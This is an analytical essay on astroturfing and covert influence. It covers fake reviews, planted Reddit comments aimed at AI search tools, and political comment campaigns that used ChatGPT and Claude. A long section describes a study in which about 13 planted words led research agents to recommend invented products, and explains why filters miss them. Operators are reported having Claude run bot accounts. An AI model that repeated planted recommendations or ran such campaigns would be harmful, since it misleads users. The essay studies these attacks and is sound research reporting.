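Small and little-known businesses have the most to gain. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared hotels' reviews on Expedia, where only paying guests could post, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. As He and colleagues summarize it, the study argued that independent hotels whose owners have only one property gain the most from fake reviews, and found differences between the two sites that fit this. Luca and Zervas (2016) used reviews flagged by Yelp's filter as a stand-in for fake ones, and found them more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or had more close competitors. The filter misses some fake reviews and flags some real ones, so these findings are about suspicious reviews, not proven fakes.

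Almost none of the Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands. This fits the expected-gain formula, because a famous brand has more to lose and gains less from one more good review. Bigger companies might also use more private channels, and The Verge's reporting on music suggests that some do. Several years ago, moderators of r/indieheads caught a major record label promoting its own artists, and in 2026 they found four accounts within a week that they believe belonged to indie labels.

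Economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless or even useful, but the Amazon data suggest that many of the products promoted this way are poor. The argument for fake reviews is that a good new product has no reputation, and a seller who expects satisfied customers to return has more reason to pay for the first few reviews. In a model by Dellarocas (2006), mainly the better sellers buy fakes, which helps shoppers find good products. On Amazon, however, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, especially for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months later, over 20 percent of those products' new ratings were one star. Some buyers may have been correcting a rating they thought too high, but a good product would not have disappointed so many of them.

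Attacks on rivals are rare on Amazon because a company has to buy a competitor's product to review it as a verified customer, and any sales the competitor loses may go to a third company. On a forum, criticizing a rival costs no more than praising oneself. Keith Presley, whose company Gudea sells tools for detecting coordinated accounts, told New York magazine that many of his clients are large firms worried about paid campaigns by smaller competitors. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the difference in cost makes his claim plausible.

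### Why competitors copy each other

Suppose two mattress companies each sell 100 mattresses a month to forum readers while both are honest. If one of them posts fake comments, it sells 130 and its rival sells 60. If both do, readers trust the forum less and each company sells 80. In this invented example, each company sells more by posting fake comments, whatever the other does, but both sell less than if neither had started. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation is greater with hundreds of sellers, because a single company's comments barely change how much people trust the forum.

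Two people in the business describe fake promotion on social media as universal, though both have sold services that are worth more if it is. Joe Lim, who ran 65,000 dummy social media accounts for paying clients, told New York magazine that everyone does this now and that whoever doesn't is behind. Dan Brahmy, who runs the bot-detection firm Cyabra, compared the market to a soccer league in which every club has bribed the referee.

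The loss of trust also hurts honest sellers and readers. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of Amazon, points out that manipulated ratings lead some shoppers to bad products and make others so doubtful of all ratings that they miss good ones. It also notes, as a possible benefit, that sellers who can't stand out through ratings may have to compete harder in other ways.

Something like the second harm is already visible on Reddit. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that she has become more suspicious of small brands, even though she would like to see more of them. Her subreddit once helped turn small brands into cult favorites, and she wonders whether it could still do that for a new one. In June, moderators of a business software forum banned all promotional posts about such software, according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*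 Some of the promotional posts that moderators have to deal with are meant for the chatbots that quote Reddit, not for its human readers.

Real enthusiasts also come under suspicion. Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* analyzed 51,129 comments from six forums about knives. For one brand, 5 percent of the accounts wrote 31 percent of the mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, about four times the share expected by chance. Yet those accounts were 4.5 years old and active in 66 subreddits, much like the accounts in a comparison group. They could belong to paid promoters or to people who really love their knives, and the data don't show which.

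The moderators of r/indieheads tried to give companies an honest way to take part by letting record labels verify their accounts and post under their own names. Dozens have signed up. But a verified label can't pass as a fan, and Michigan Public reported that promoters commonly believe disclosure hurts a post's performance. Labels that would suffer little if caught posing as fans therefore have little reason to join.

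## Planting recommendations for AI search tools to repeat

A forum comment normally reaches only the people who open the thread, but when an AI search tool repeats it, it also reaches people who have never visited the forum. Someone who asks ChatGPT which mattress is best for a sore back may get a short list of what Reddit users recommend, with a link that few will click. If a mattress company planted one of those recommendations, anyone who asks a similar question may mistake its advertisement for advice from ordinary users.

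Marketers use the terms generative engine optimization (GEO) and answer engine optimization (AEO) for anything a company does to web content so that AI tools will retrieve and repeat it. Companies do much of this openly, for example by adding statistics and quotations to their own websites. Sonos, Spotify and Wayfair have joined discussions on Reddit to answer customers or correct inaccurate claims, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). GEO becomes astroturfing when a marketer posts the recommendation under a fake persona.

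OpenAI and Google both license Reddit's content, and their tools use it heavily. Axios cited an analysis by the search analytics company Ahrefs in which Reddit appeared in 5.5 percent of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and no other source appeared more often. Marketers are also getting fewer visitors from ordinary search. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that customers of HubSpot, a marketing software company, saw their unpaid search traffic fall 27 percent in a year. HubSpot published that figure while launching a tool for AEO, so it had a reason to emphasize the decline. The firm RedRover advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts" to improve its clients' position in both ordinary and AI search.

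### From a question to a cited thread

Deep-research agents, the AI tools that rely most on searching, run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. One language model breaks the question into parts, and others write search queries for each part. The search engine returns a list of links, each with a snippet of about 25 words from the page. Some agents read only the snippets, while others open the pages. The agent then shortens this material, often by keeping the passages most similar to the question, and a model writes the report from what is left.

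None of these steps checks whether a commenter has slept on the mattress. Tingwei Zhang, a researcher at Cornell Tech, said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. His colleague Hal Triedman added that the tools in effect leave it to Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors to decide what is trustworthy. The tools can repeat bad advice even when nobody is trying to manipulate them, as when Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

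The dozens of searches behind an answer tend to return the same pages, so they dilute any single comment less than might be expected. The queries are variations on one question, and a search engine puts much the same results at the top for all of them. Google also favors forums. PPC Land notes that by late 2024, one analysis had found Reddit in the results for 97.5 percent of product review searches. A narrow subject, such as how to cancel one company's internet service, may have only a few useful threads. ChatGPT sometimes narrows the search further. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which it searched ten years of a single subreddit, which supplied six of the eight citations.

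In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often this happens. They chose subjects on which people seek community advice and someone might benefit from manipulating it. They had a language model rephrase each starting question ten times, and randomly drew 11 topics with 176 questions in total. The topics included brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, dating apps for divorced men over 50 and canceling Comcast's Xfinity internet service. They put the questions to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google's search results.

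User-generated content, meaning text or video that anyone can add to a site, made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved. More than half of it came from Reddit. These shares would probably be lower for a random sample of questions, because the researchers picked subjects that people discuss on forums.

The researchers called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. STORM retrieved one page for 16 different questions. It had 48 recurring pages for the Xfinity topic but only one for weight-loss supplements, where the researchers think sites such as those of health authorities dominate. Of the 54 pages that recurred in Co-STORM, 37 also recurred in STORM. A seller therefore doesn't have to guess how a customer will phrase the question, or even which of these two agents the customer will use.

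### Thirteen words in a simulation

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a sentence planted on such a page would end up in the reports. They considered it unethical to post fake recommendations on the live web, so they wrote software that sat between the agent and the search engine. Whenever the search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the page's snippet, recommending a product or service that does not exist.

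In one test, the added sentence told readers to choose Sol Azteca for the best Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM cited the Reddit thread and presented this one anonymous sentence as a general opinion, reporting that Sol Azteca was "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine."

The chance that a report names the product has two parts:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

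Exposure means the search returned the page and the agent received the planted words. The products were invented, so no report named one without exposure, and the formula is therefore exact apart from rounding. For Co-STORM, the formula gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or about 31 percent of all reports. The table shows the results when the researchers altered one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
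|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the planted words | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the product, if the agent received the words | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| **Report named the product, all runs** | **30.7%** | **37.1%** | **21.7%** |
| Report cited the altered page, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

According to the paper's introduction and results, 38 to 51 percent of reports mentioned the product when the agent had received the planted text. The abstract gives the same range for how often reports cited the text, but leaves out that condition. For a seller who cares about everyone who asks, the relevant range is 22 to 37 percent, which is still a lot for one sentence.

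Altering more pages made reports more likely to name the product, but each extra page added much less than the first. The share of STORM's reports that named it was 37.1 percent with one altered page per topic and 45.8 percent with three, a gain of a little over 4 percentage points per extra page. The gain per extra page was about 5 points for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink. In ordinary forum advertising, by contrast, a second comment in another thread might reach as many new readers as the first. A company that wants to influence AI answers therefore has more reason than an ordinary advertiser to focus on a few well-placed threads instead of flooding a forum.

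The subject mattered too. Once exposed, Co-STORM named the fake roadside assistance company in 67 percent of reports and STORM named it in all of them. Co-STORM named BananaCoin, a fake cryptocurrency, in 30 percent of reports, and STORM named it in none. The researchers guess that the models are more skeptical of an unknown coin than of an unknown towing service. These rates are rough because each topic had only 11 to 33 questions.

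The snippet test generously assumes that the planted words appear in the snippet every time the page comes up. A real search engine decides which 25 words of a thread to show, and it may well choose others. The researchers call their results conservative because they put the planted words at the end, but that matters little in a snippet the agent usually reads whole.

Their second test is closer to what happens to an ordinary comment. They fetched whole Reddit threads from an archive, with a median length of about 1,000 words, and added a passage of about 130 words at the bottom of three pages per topic. The passage was at most 4 percent of all the text the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31 percent of all reports named the product. This is better evidence that a planted comment can work, because the planted text had to compete with real comments and get through each agent's process for selecting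 material.

The citations did not always help a reader trace the claim. In one of these reports, OmniThink praised the imaginary Sol Azteca and cited the websites of two real restaurants in Austin as its sources.

### Why filters miss a planted sentence

Zhang and colleagues also tried several defenses and concluded that none stopped the attack without making the reports worse. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than their results support.

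The simplest defense is to ignore user-generated sites. When the researchers blocked eight large platforms, Co-STORM used about ten pages per question instead of twelve or thirteen. Another model rated the quality of its reports, and the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that such scores don't capture what readers lose when first-hand experience disappears. They are probably right for questions about brunch or a confusing cancellation process, but they did not measure that loss. A blocklist also misses small forums and any other unlisted site where strangers can post.

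They next tried software that detects unnatural text. Older attacks on AI search used strings of near-gibberish, which a filter can catch because the words are hard to predict. The planted recommendations were more predictable than real comments, so such a filter would discard the real comments and keep the planted ones. Three versions of the software scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

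Comparing the finished reports did not work either. A report with a planted product was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on different questions about the same topic were to each other. This is unsurprising, because the attack changed only a sentence or so. An AI tool in real use would not have a clean report to compare against anyway.

Having a language model judge each retrieved passage may be more promising. The researchers calculated that checking only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11 percent, but they did not report how many planted sentences this would catch. It might not catch many. Zhang told 404 Media that it is hard to tell a planted comment from a real one by the text alone, since real people also recommend restaurants.

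### What the commercial tools cite

Few shoppers use STORM or OmniThink. OpenAI's and Google's research agents run their searches on the companies' own servers, so the researchers could not alter what the agents retrieve. They could only ask them the same 176 questions and examine the citations. Gemini Deep Research cited 5,157 sources, of which 623, or 12.1 percent, were user-generated. It cited one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity 19 times. OpenAI Deep Research cited 748 sources, of which only three were user-generated.

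Gemini therefore looks exposed to planted comments, and OpenAI's agent much less so. Citations are incomplete evidence, though, because an agent can use a page without citing it. The result for OpenAI Deep Research also may not apply to the ordinary search in ChatGPT, which is a different product. The open agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether newer models would be less likely to recommend an unknown brand. It also planted only one product at a time. If ten mattress companies all post in the same thread, a report can't present each of them as the favorite.

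A planted comment can also lose much of its value when an AI company changes its search. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI answers. Reddit supplied 3.83 percent of ChatGPT's search citations from mid-July to August 7, 2026, and an average of 0.52 percent in the days after August 14, a fall of 86 percent. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell 31 percent in Google's AI Mode and 11 percent in AI Overviews. Promptwatch did not know the cause and could not rule out a fault in its data. Mohanadasan found that the drop depended on the question and that ChatGPT had not excluded Reddit entirely.

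Search results can shift even within a study. In the clean runs, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about which of two vacuum cleaners was better. But in the attack runs on a single page, Zhang and colleagues list no exposure for OmniThink on that topic, and they do not explain why. If the video had dropped out of the results, a company that had paid for a comment under it would have lost its money.

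### Peptides on r/Biohackers

The best-documented complaint about GEO on a forum comes from r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. It has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. Peptides, a broad class of mostly injected compounds, have become a popular subject there. Some are approved drugs, while others have been tested only on animals.

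In late May 2026, the moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved those subjects into weekly threads. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, quotes their explanation that "companies are using us for AEO". The moderators also cited a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use, which they said had hurt the quality of posts.

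One moderator, whose interview PPC Land summarizes, did not much mind people recommending products in threads, since that kind of marketing has always existed. The moderator was more worried about threads that open with a vague question nearly everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. These threads attract many replies, which the moderator believes makes AI tools more likely to use them, and brands then work their names into the discussion. The health risk made this more urgent, because teenagers ask on the forum about compounds that might make them taller. Moving new posts into weekly threads does not affect old posts that AI tools have already found.

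Zhang and colleagues responded by testing similar questions. They collected posts from subreddits such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides in which people were deciding whether to take something, and kept those about compounds with little good evidence behind them. They turned these into 460 questions for Co-STORM and planted a snippet in which a supposed user described switching to a better compound, which did not exist. Co-STORM received the planted words for 99 questions and recommended the fake compound in 46 of those reports. In the formula, this is 0.215 × 0.465 = 0.10. Exposure was much lower because the questions were more varied, but once Co-STORM had the text, it was about as likely to repeat it as in the main test.

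One of the reports shows how a single planted remark can gain authority when the agent merges it with a real statistic about patients. The clean version cited 42 reviews on Drugs.com and said that 19 percent of users had found a certain drug less effective. The altered version added that some of that 19 percent had switched to the fake compound and got better results.

After Koebler's article, a moderator of r/Biohackers sent 404 Media an example of suspected manipulation. Someone had started a thread titled "LDL Still High on Reta + low carb diet" to ask for advice about cholesterol. ("Reta" is retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug.) The post included screenshots from an app called PepPal Peptide Dose Tracker. Once others had commented, the poster edited in a link to the app, saying people kept asking about it. The moderator concluded that the app's creators were behind the thread,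 deleted it and told the poster not to promote products they were affiliated with. The moderator also said bots had written some of the comments.

This may well be right, as the link appeared only after the thread had an audience. But a satisfied user could have posted the same screenshots and added the same link, and the published account includes no admission, payment record or technical evidence tying the poster to the company. The account also doesn't show that any AI tool repeated the thread, or that the poster wanted one to. An app company has an obvious reason to advertise to 830,000 people interested in peptides even if no chatbot repeats the post.

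Moderators constantly face this problem because they can see what an account posts on their forum, when it edits a post and who replies, but not who paid for it. TechSpot reports that the suspicious accounts on r/Biohackers often had typical posting histories, and that some belonged to real people whom companies had paid or rewarded. Statistics don't reveal who was paid either, as Vijeh found with the knife enthusiasts. One moderator called the work "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent people. Restricting the whole subject spared the moderators from judging each poster, but it also stopped honest peptide users from starting threads.

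### Whether GEO raises sales

The companies that sell GEO mostly measure success by how often AI tools cite or mention a client. Shanzila Ahmed, who runs the agency ReachLLM, said she had got clients' posts into ChatGPT within a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*. Reddit later removed some of them, and her solution was to publish new content regularly, which makes GEO more a running expense for the client than a one-time investment. The article also reports that Profound, a GEO startup, passed a $1 billion valuation in 2026. That shows investors expect companies to keep paying for GEO, though companies might do so even if it doesn't increase their sales.

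OtterlyAI, another company in the business, first reported its Reddit experiment as a success and later had to report that it had failed. According to *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), the company set up four subreddits for a 60-day experiment and supplied the engagement itself. The 240 posts earned 474 citations in AI answers, or about two per post. Reddit then removed all four communities for content manipulation, and the company lost their 1,485 subscribers and every page the AI tools had cited. Its first report had not taken this loss into account. The citation count is also the vendor's own and doesn't measure sales.

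Zhang and colleagues cite two case studies in which agencies credit Reddit marketing with commercial results: more trial signups for an AI video company, and a better image and greater visibility in AI answers for a brand. These case studies are advertisements, and they are weaker evidence than the Amazon data on fake reviews. Agencies choose which clients to write about, and a growing company's signups might have risen anyway.

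*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on GEO, ranks types of evidence. It puts randomized field trials and strong natural experiments with real traffic records at the top, because only they can show an effect on clicks or purchases. Controlled tests on a reproducible research system come three levels lower. They can show what happens inside that system, but not whether a commercial product would do the same. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues belongs at this level. The survey mentions one study with real traffic records, by Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), but says that a placebo test limits what the study can establish about cause and effect. A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none, as He and colleagues did with false deletion dates on Amazon.

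A company deciding whether to try this would need one more term than the simulation measured:

expected sales = questions asked × Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure] × Pr[purchase given mention]

Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a research agent about mattresses for a sore back, and a planted comment gets its mattress recommended as often as planted comments got their products recommended with STORM. The mattress would appear in 371 reports. If one reader in 200 then bought it, at $200 profit each, the comment would earn about $370 a month. If the comment had a 50 percent chance of surviving moderation, and the agent saw it only a quarter of the times it retrieved the thread, the expected profit would fall to about $46. That is more than a hundred times the 40 cents estimated earlier as the cost of a comment from an established account. At that cost, the comment would break even if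 about one in 23,000 readers of the recommendation bought the mattress.

The number of questions, the discounts and the purchase rate are all invented, and nobody has published a reliable purchase rate. But a comment costs so little that a seller has little need to know the rate before trying. A bigger risk is that Reddit will remove everything at once, as it did to OtterlyAI. Reddit's communications chief, Adam Collins, raised another with Axios, warning that brands using Reddit to "hack" their presence on AI platforms risk annoying their customers there with no guarantee of a benefit elsewhere.

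## Political comment campaigns and the people who pay for them

Unlike a mattress company, a party or a ministry has no sales figures to compare before and after a comment campaign. Whether the comments succeeded depends on what it wanted them to achieve.

Some political clients want it to look as if most people agree with them, which works only if other people see the comments. A marketing company in the Philippines flooded comment sections for this purpose. Other clients want to silence critics, and a threat can do that even if only its target reads it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement, for example, told ChatGPT about harassment of dissidents. Clients may also want people to doubt an opponent. Accounts tied to a Chinese network complained on X that ChatGPT had exposed their data, which OpenAI says never happened. Comments can also advertise something else, such as a supposed think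 tank in Israel that operators in Russia were promoting.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose models the operators used. These companies can read what a suspicious customer typed, including drafts, instructions and memos to superiors. OpenAI published its first cases in May 2024, on operations tied to Russia, China and Israel, among others, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). OpenAI usually rates an operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 based on how far it has spread beyond its own accounts.

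### Comments for a president

The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a campaign it calls High Five and connects to Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing company in the Philippines. The operators had ChatGPT analyze social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Bongbong Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, typically up to ten words long, in English or Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. The comments praised Marcos or criticized his vice president, Sara Duterte, sometimes calling her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*.

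On Facebook, the operators replied to mainstream news reports from accounts that typically had no friends. According to their prompts, they wanted to flood the comment sections. They generated several hundred comments for one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, but that report drew about 23,000 comments. If they posted 500, they supplied about 2 percent of the discussion. On TikTok, they ran five channels that promoted Marcos, and dozens of accounts with ten or fewer followers commented under the videos. The channels had 6,000 to 12,000 followers each, and views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million, though some of this audience may also have been fake.

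It is much easier to fake a majority on one's own page, as another campaign in the same report shows. Its operators, who probably worked from China, posted a TikTok video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. Baloch is a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investments in Balochistan. The operators had ChatGPT write 220 comments in English and Urdu reacting to the video, which displayed 199 comments in all, so most of those were probably theirs. But few people visit such a page unless someone brings them there, whereas comments on a popular page have readers but are easily lost among the others.

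OpenAI estimated that High Five posted at least thousands of comments. Most of the comments it found received no likes, shares or replies, and the rest received only single-digit numbers. The operators apparently still valued the model, because they seem to have tried several times to return after OpenAI banned them.

It isn't clear who paid for the campaign, and comments that praise Marcos don't prove that he or his office ordered them. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the campaign, probably aimed at a current client and future ones, along with ordinary marketing material, as one would expect from an agency with several clients.

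### Campaigns for hire

In 2025 Anthropic banned a customer that ran a for-profit "influence-as-a-service" operation, using its Claude models to run over a hundred social media accounts that pushed clients' political narratives. Claude wrote text and decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts, according to Candid.Technology. The operation told accounts to respond with humor or sarcasm if someone accused them of being bots. At least four campaigns used the network. They resembled government campaigns, but investigators found no link to any government.

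Such a service can spread the cost of its accounts over several clients, and established accounts were by far the largest expense in the estimate for 10,000 comments. Goldstein and colleagues expected this kind of business to grow, but one case doesn't show that it has.

The client is not always a government or a party. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in defense of Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Russian-speaking users translated articles about the case into Argentinian Spanish, and other members of the network, including a for-hire operator in Pakistan, generated their own content. Most of the comments replied to articles that the network itself had produced.

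The exception was a set of comments attacking *Rolling Stone Argentina*, which had published an unflattering article about Rudnev. The operators left these comments under the magazine's posts about music. One user replied "eh????" to a comment about Rudnev under a picture of a musician. The network's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI did not identify who had hired the operator in Pakistan.

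Comments can also be a small item in a larger contract. One ChatGPT user was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could offer unnamed clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Other prompts were about political campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so that figure is an asking price that perhaps nobody paid.

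A single prompt from the same user produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet had over 150,000 views and another had 57. The account that posted the first had over 600,000 followers, about 725 times as many as the account that posted the second. The comparison is imperfect because the tweets weren't identical, but the same model wrote them all at the same time for the same purpose. A contractor who controls popular accounts is selling access to an audience, which the client can't get from ChatGPT.

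### Chinese police and their critics

The most detailed account of a state's own commenters comes from one ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The teams said they were active on Chinese networks and on more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI found posts online that matched the reports, but its models did not appear to have generated those posts. The reports mentioned experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

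Many of these operations were meant to make critics stop posting. According to the user, operators left abusive replies under the posts of Hui Bo, a dissident on X, provoked him into replying and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. The user also described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for another dissident, Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on posts like these in 2023.

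According to the status reports, some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify this, and Hui and at least two other targets were still active at the end of November 2025. But low engagement would be a poor measure of whether such a campaign worked, because threatening comments can intimidate a dissident even if nobody else responds to them. The user also described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family. Offline threats of this kind make online ones more believable, which gives a police force an advantage over a marketing agency.

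Engagement matters much more when the aim is to discredit a politician. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report listed hashtags, and OpenAI traced one that called Takaichi a right-wing "symbiont" to small numbers of posts on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel OpenAI found had more than four, which is too few to do Takaichi much damage. There may once have been more posts and views, because platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, by the user's own count.

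Comments can also supply material for an article. The operators who attacked Baloch had ChatGPT write dozens of criticisms of *Reversed Front*, a game that imagines resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. They then posted a long article on a forum claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. OpenAI noted that one user claimed to work for China's propaganda department, but it had no independent evidence of that. The operators did less well on Reddit, where one post got 44 upvotes and two others were blocked or removed.

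### Complaints about American data centers

Two more Chinese campaigns concerned American technology. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes one, which it calls "Data Center Bandwagon", to a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team had ChatGPT write comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centers for their electricity bills. It also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants are paid to be available when demand peaks. Accounts that were probably fake posted the comments and comic strips on X, with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

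The same team also targeted Chinese people abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. The team also posed as Chinese immigrants, including students, mothers and clerks, in messages urging a YouTuber to have a former Chinese police officer talk about America's "dark side". These messages were meant for the YouTuber alone, who could have reached far more people than the fake immigrants could.

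OpenAI calls the other campaign "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators used terms typical of China's public security system, and one described the accounts as a "water army". OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators. They asked for short comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Most of the posts on X drew little or no visible engagement.

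The accounts that complained about ChatGPT leaking their data did not use ChatGPT to write their posts, but they seem to have belonged to the same network as the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts. OpenAI connected the two groups because the first repeatedly amplified the second, and because accounts from both quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that tweet were new and had few or no followers, which makes coincidence unlikely.

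OpenAI has a stake in these findings. It needs data centers to run its models, and in its report it describes American AI infrastructure as a foundation of US technological leadership. In the second case, it was also investigating accusations against itself. Yet it gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest possible rating and said neither campaign appeared to have gained much authentic engagement. If OpenAI had wanted to blame China for the opposition to data centers, it would have had reason to make the campaigns look stronger.

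Readers may draw that conclusion anyway. OpenAI's report does not support SlashGear's headline, *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. The article cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans would oppose a data center near them than a nuclear power plant. A few barely noticed comments can't explain that. The report also doesn't show that the comments about electricity prices were wrong. As with the mattress reviews, fake accounts may be making an accurate claim. Real opponents of data centers could still lose credibility because a contractor used their argument.

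### Publicity for a front organization

The International Burke Institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that users in Russia had been promoting the institute with comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some of these comments came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from apparently ordinary users who posted little else. On Substack, the institute's account also replied to real writers, usually with a request to follow its channel. A reply under a popular newsletter can reach that newsletter's readers, much as a comment on an old Reddit thread can reach people who find the thread through Google.

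The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but an article on the website calls a former German government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname in Germany. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the site and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Linking to an institute's index can make a stranger's claim that Germany is in decline harder to ignore, because the index looks like evidence.

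Fortune (2026) reached one listed author who had not known that the site was using her name, and noted that other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current and former experts on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute said it was a legitimate think tank. It is not known who paid for the comments, because OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to the institute or to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it.

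The comments did little for the institute. Typical posts had few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. Telegram channels associated with the operation had more followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each.

The same operators produced both comments and articles in an Iranian case that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls "Bogus Bylines". They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), roughly a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles, more of them after war broke out between the United States and Iran. One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelancer, but Instagram's transparency page listed his account as based in Iran.

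The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these drew relatively few likes, views or replies, while one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Unlike the comments, the articles ran in outlets that already had readers.

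OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify the firm. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). He thought a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. Better prose made less difference to comments, which Iran-linked operators were already producing in bulk. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a group that prompted ChatGPT in Persian for short comments in English and Spanish, then posted them on X from accounts posing as residents of the countries concerned.

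### What a contractor earns

The client of a comment campaign wants opinions to change, or critics to stop, while the contractor wants to be paid. The contractor's side of the decision looks like this:

contractor's expected gain = fee + (chance of renewal × value of renewal) − cost of the campaign

This formula doesn't include changes in people's opinions, so persuasion helps the contractor only if the client notices it and renews the contract because of it. A client who can't measure opinion will probably measure something easier, such as the number of comments.

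Suppose a party pays a contractor $5,000 for 10,000 comments. By the earlier estimate, posting them from new accounts costs $760 and leaves a profit of $4,240. Using established accounts raises the cost to $3,991 and cuts the profit to $1,009. Established accounts would serve the client better because their comments are more likely to get past moderators and be believed. But if the client only counts comments, it pays the same for either kind, and the contractor earns about four times as much by using new accounts.

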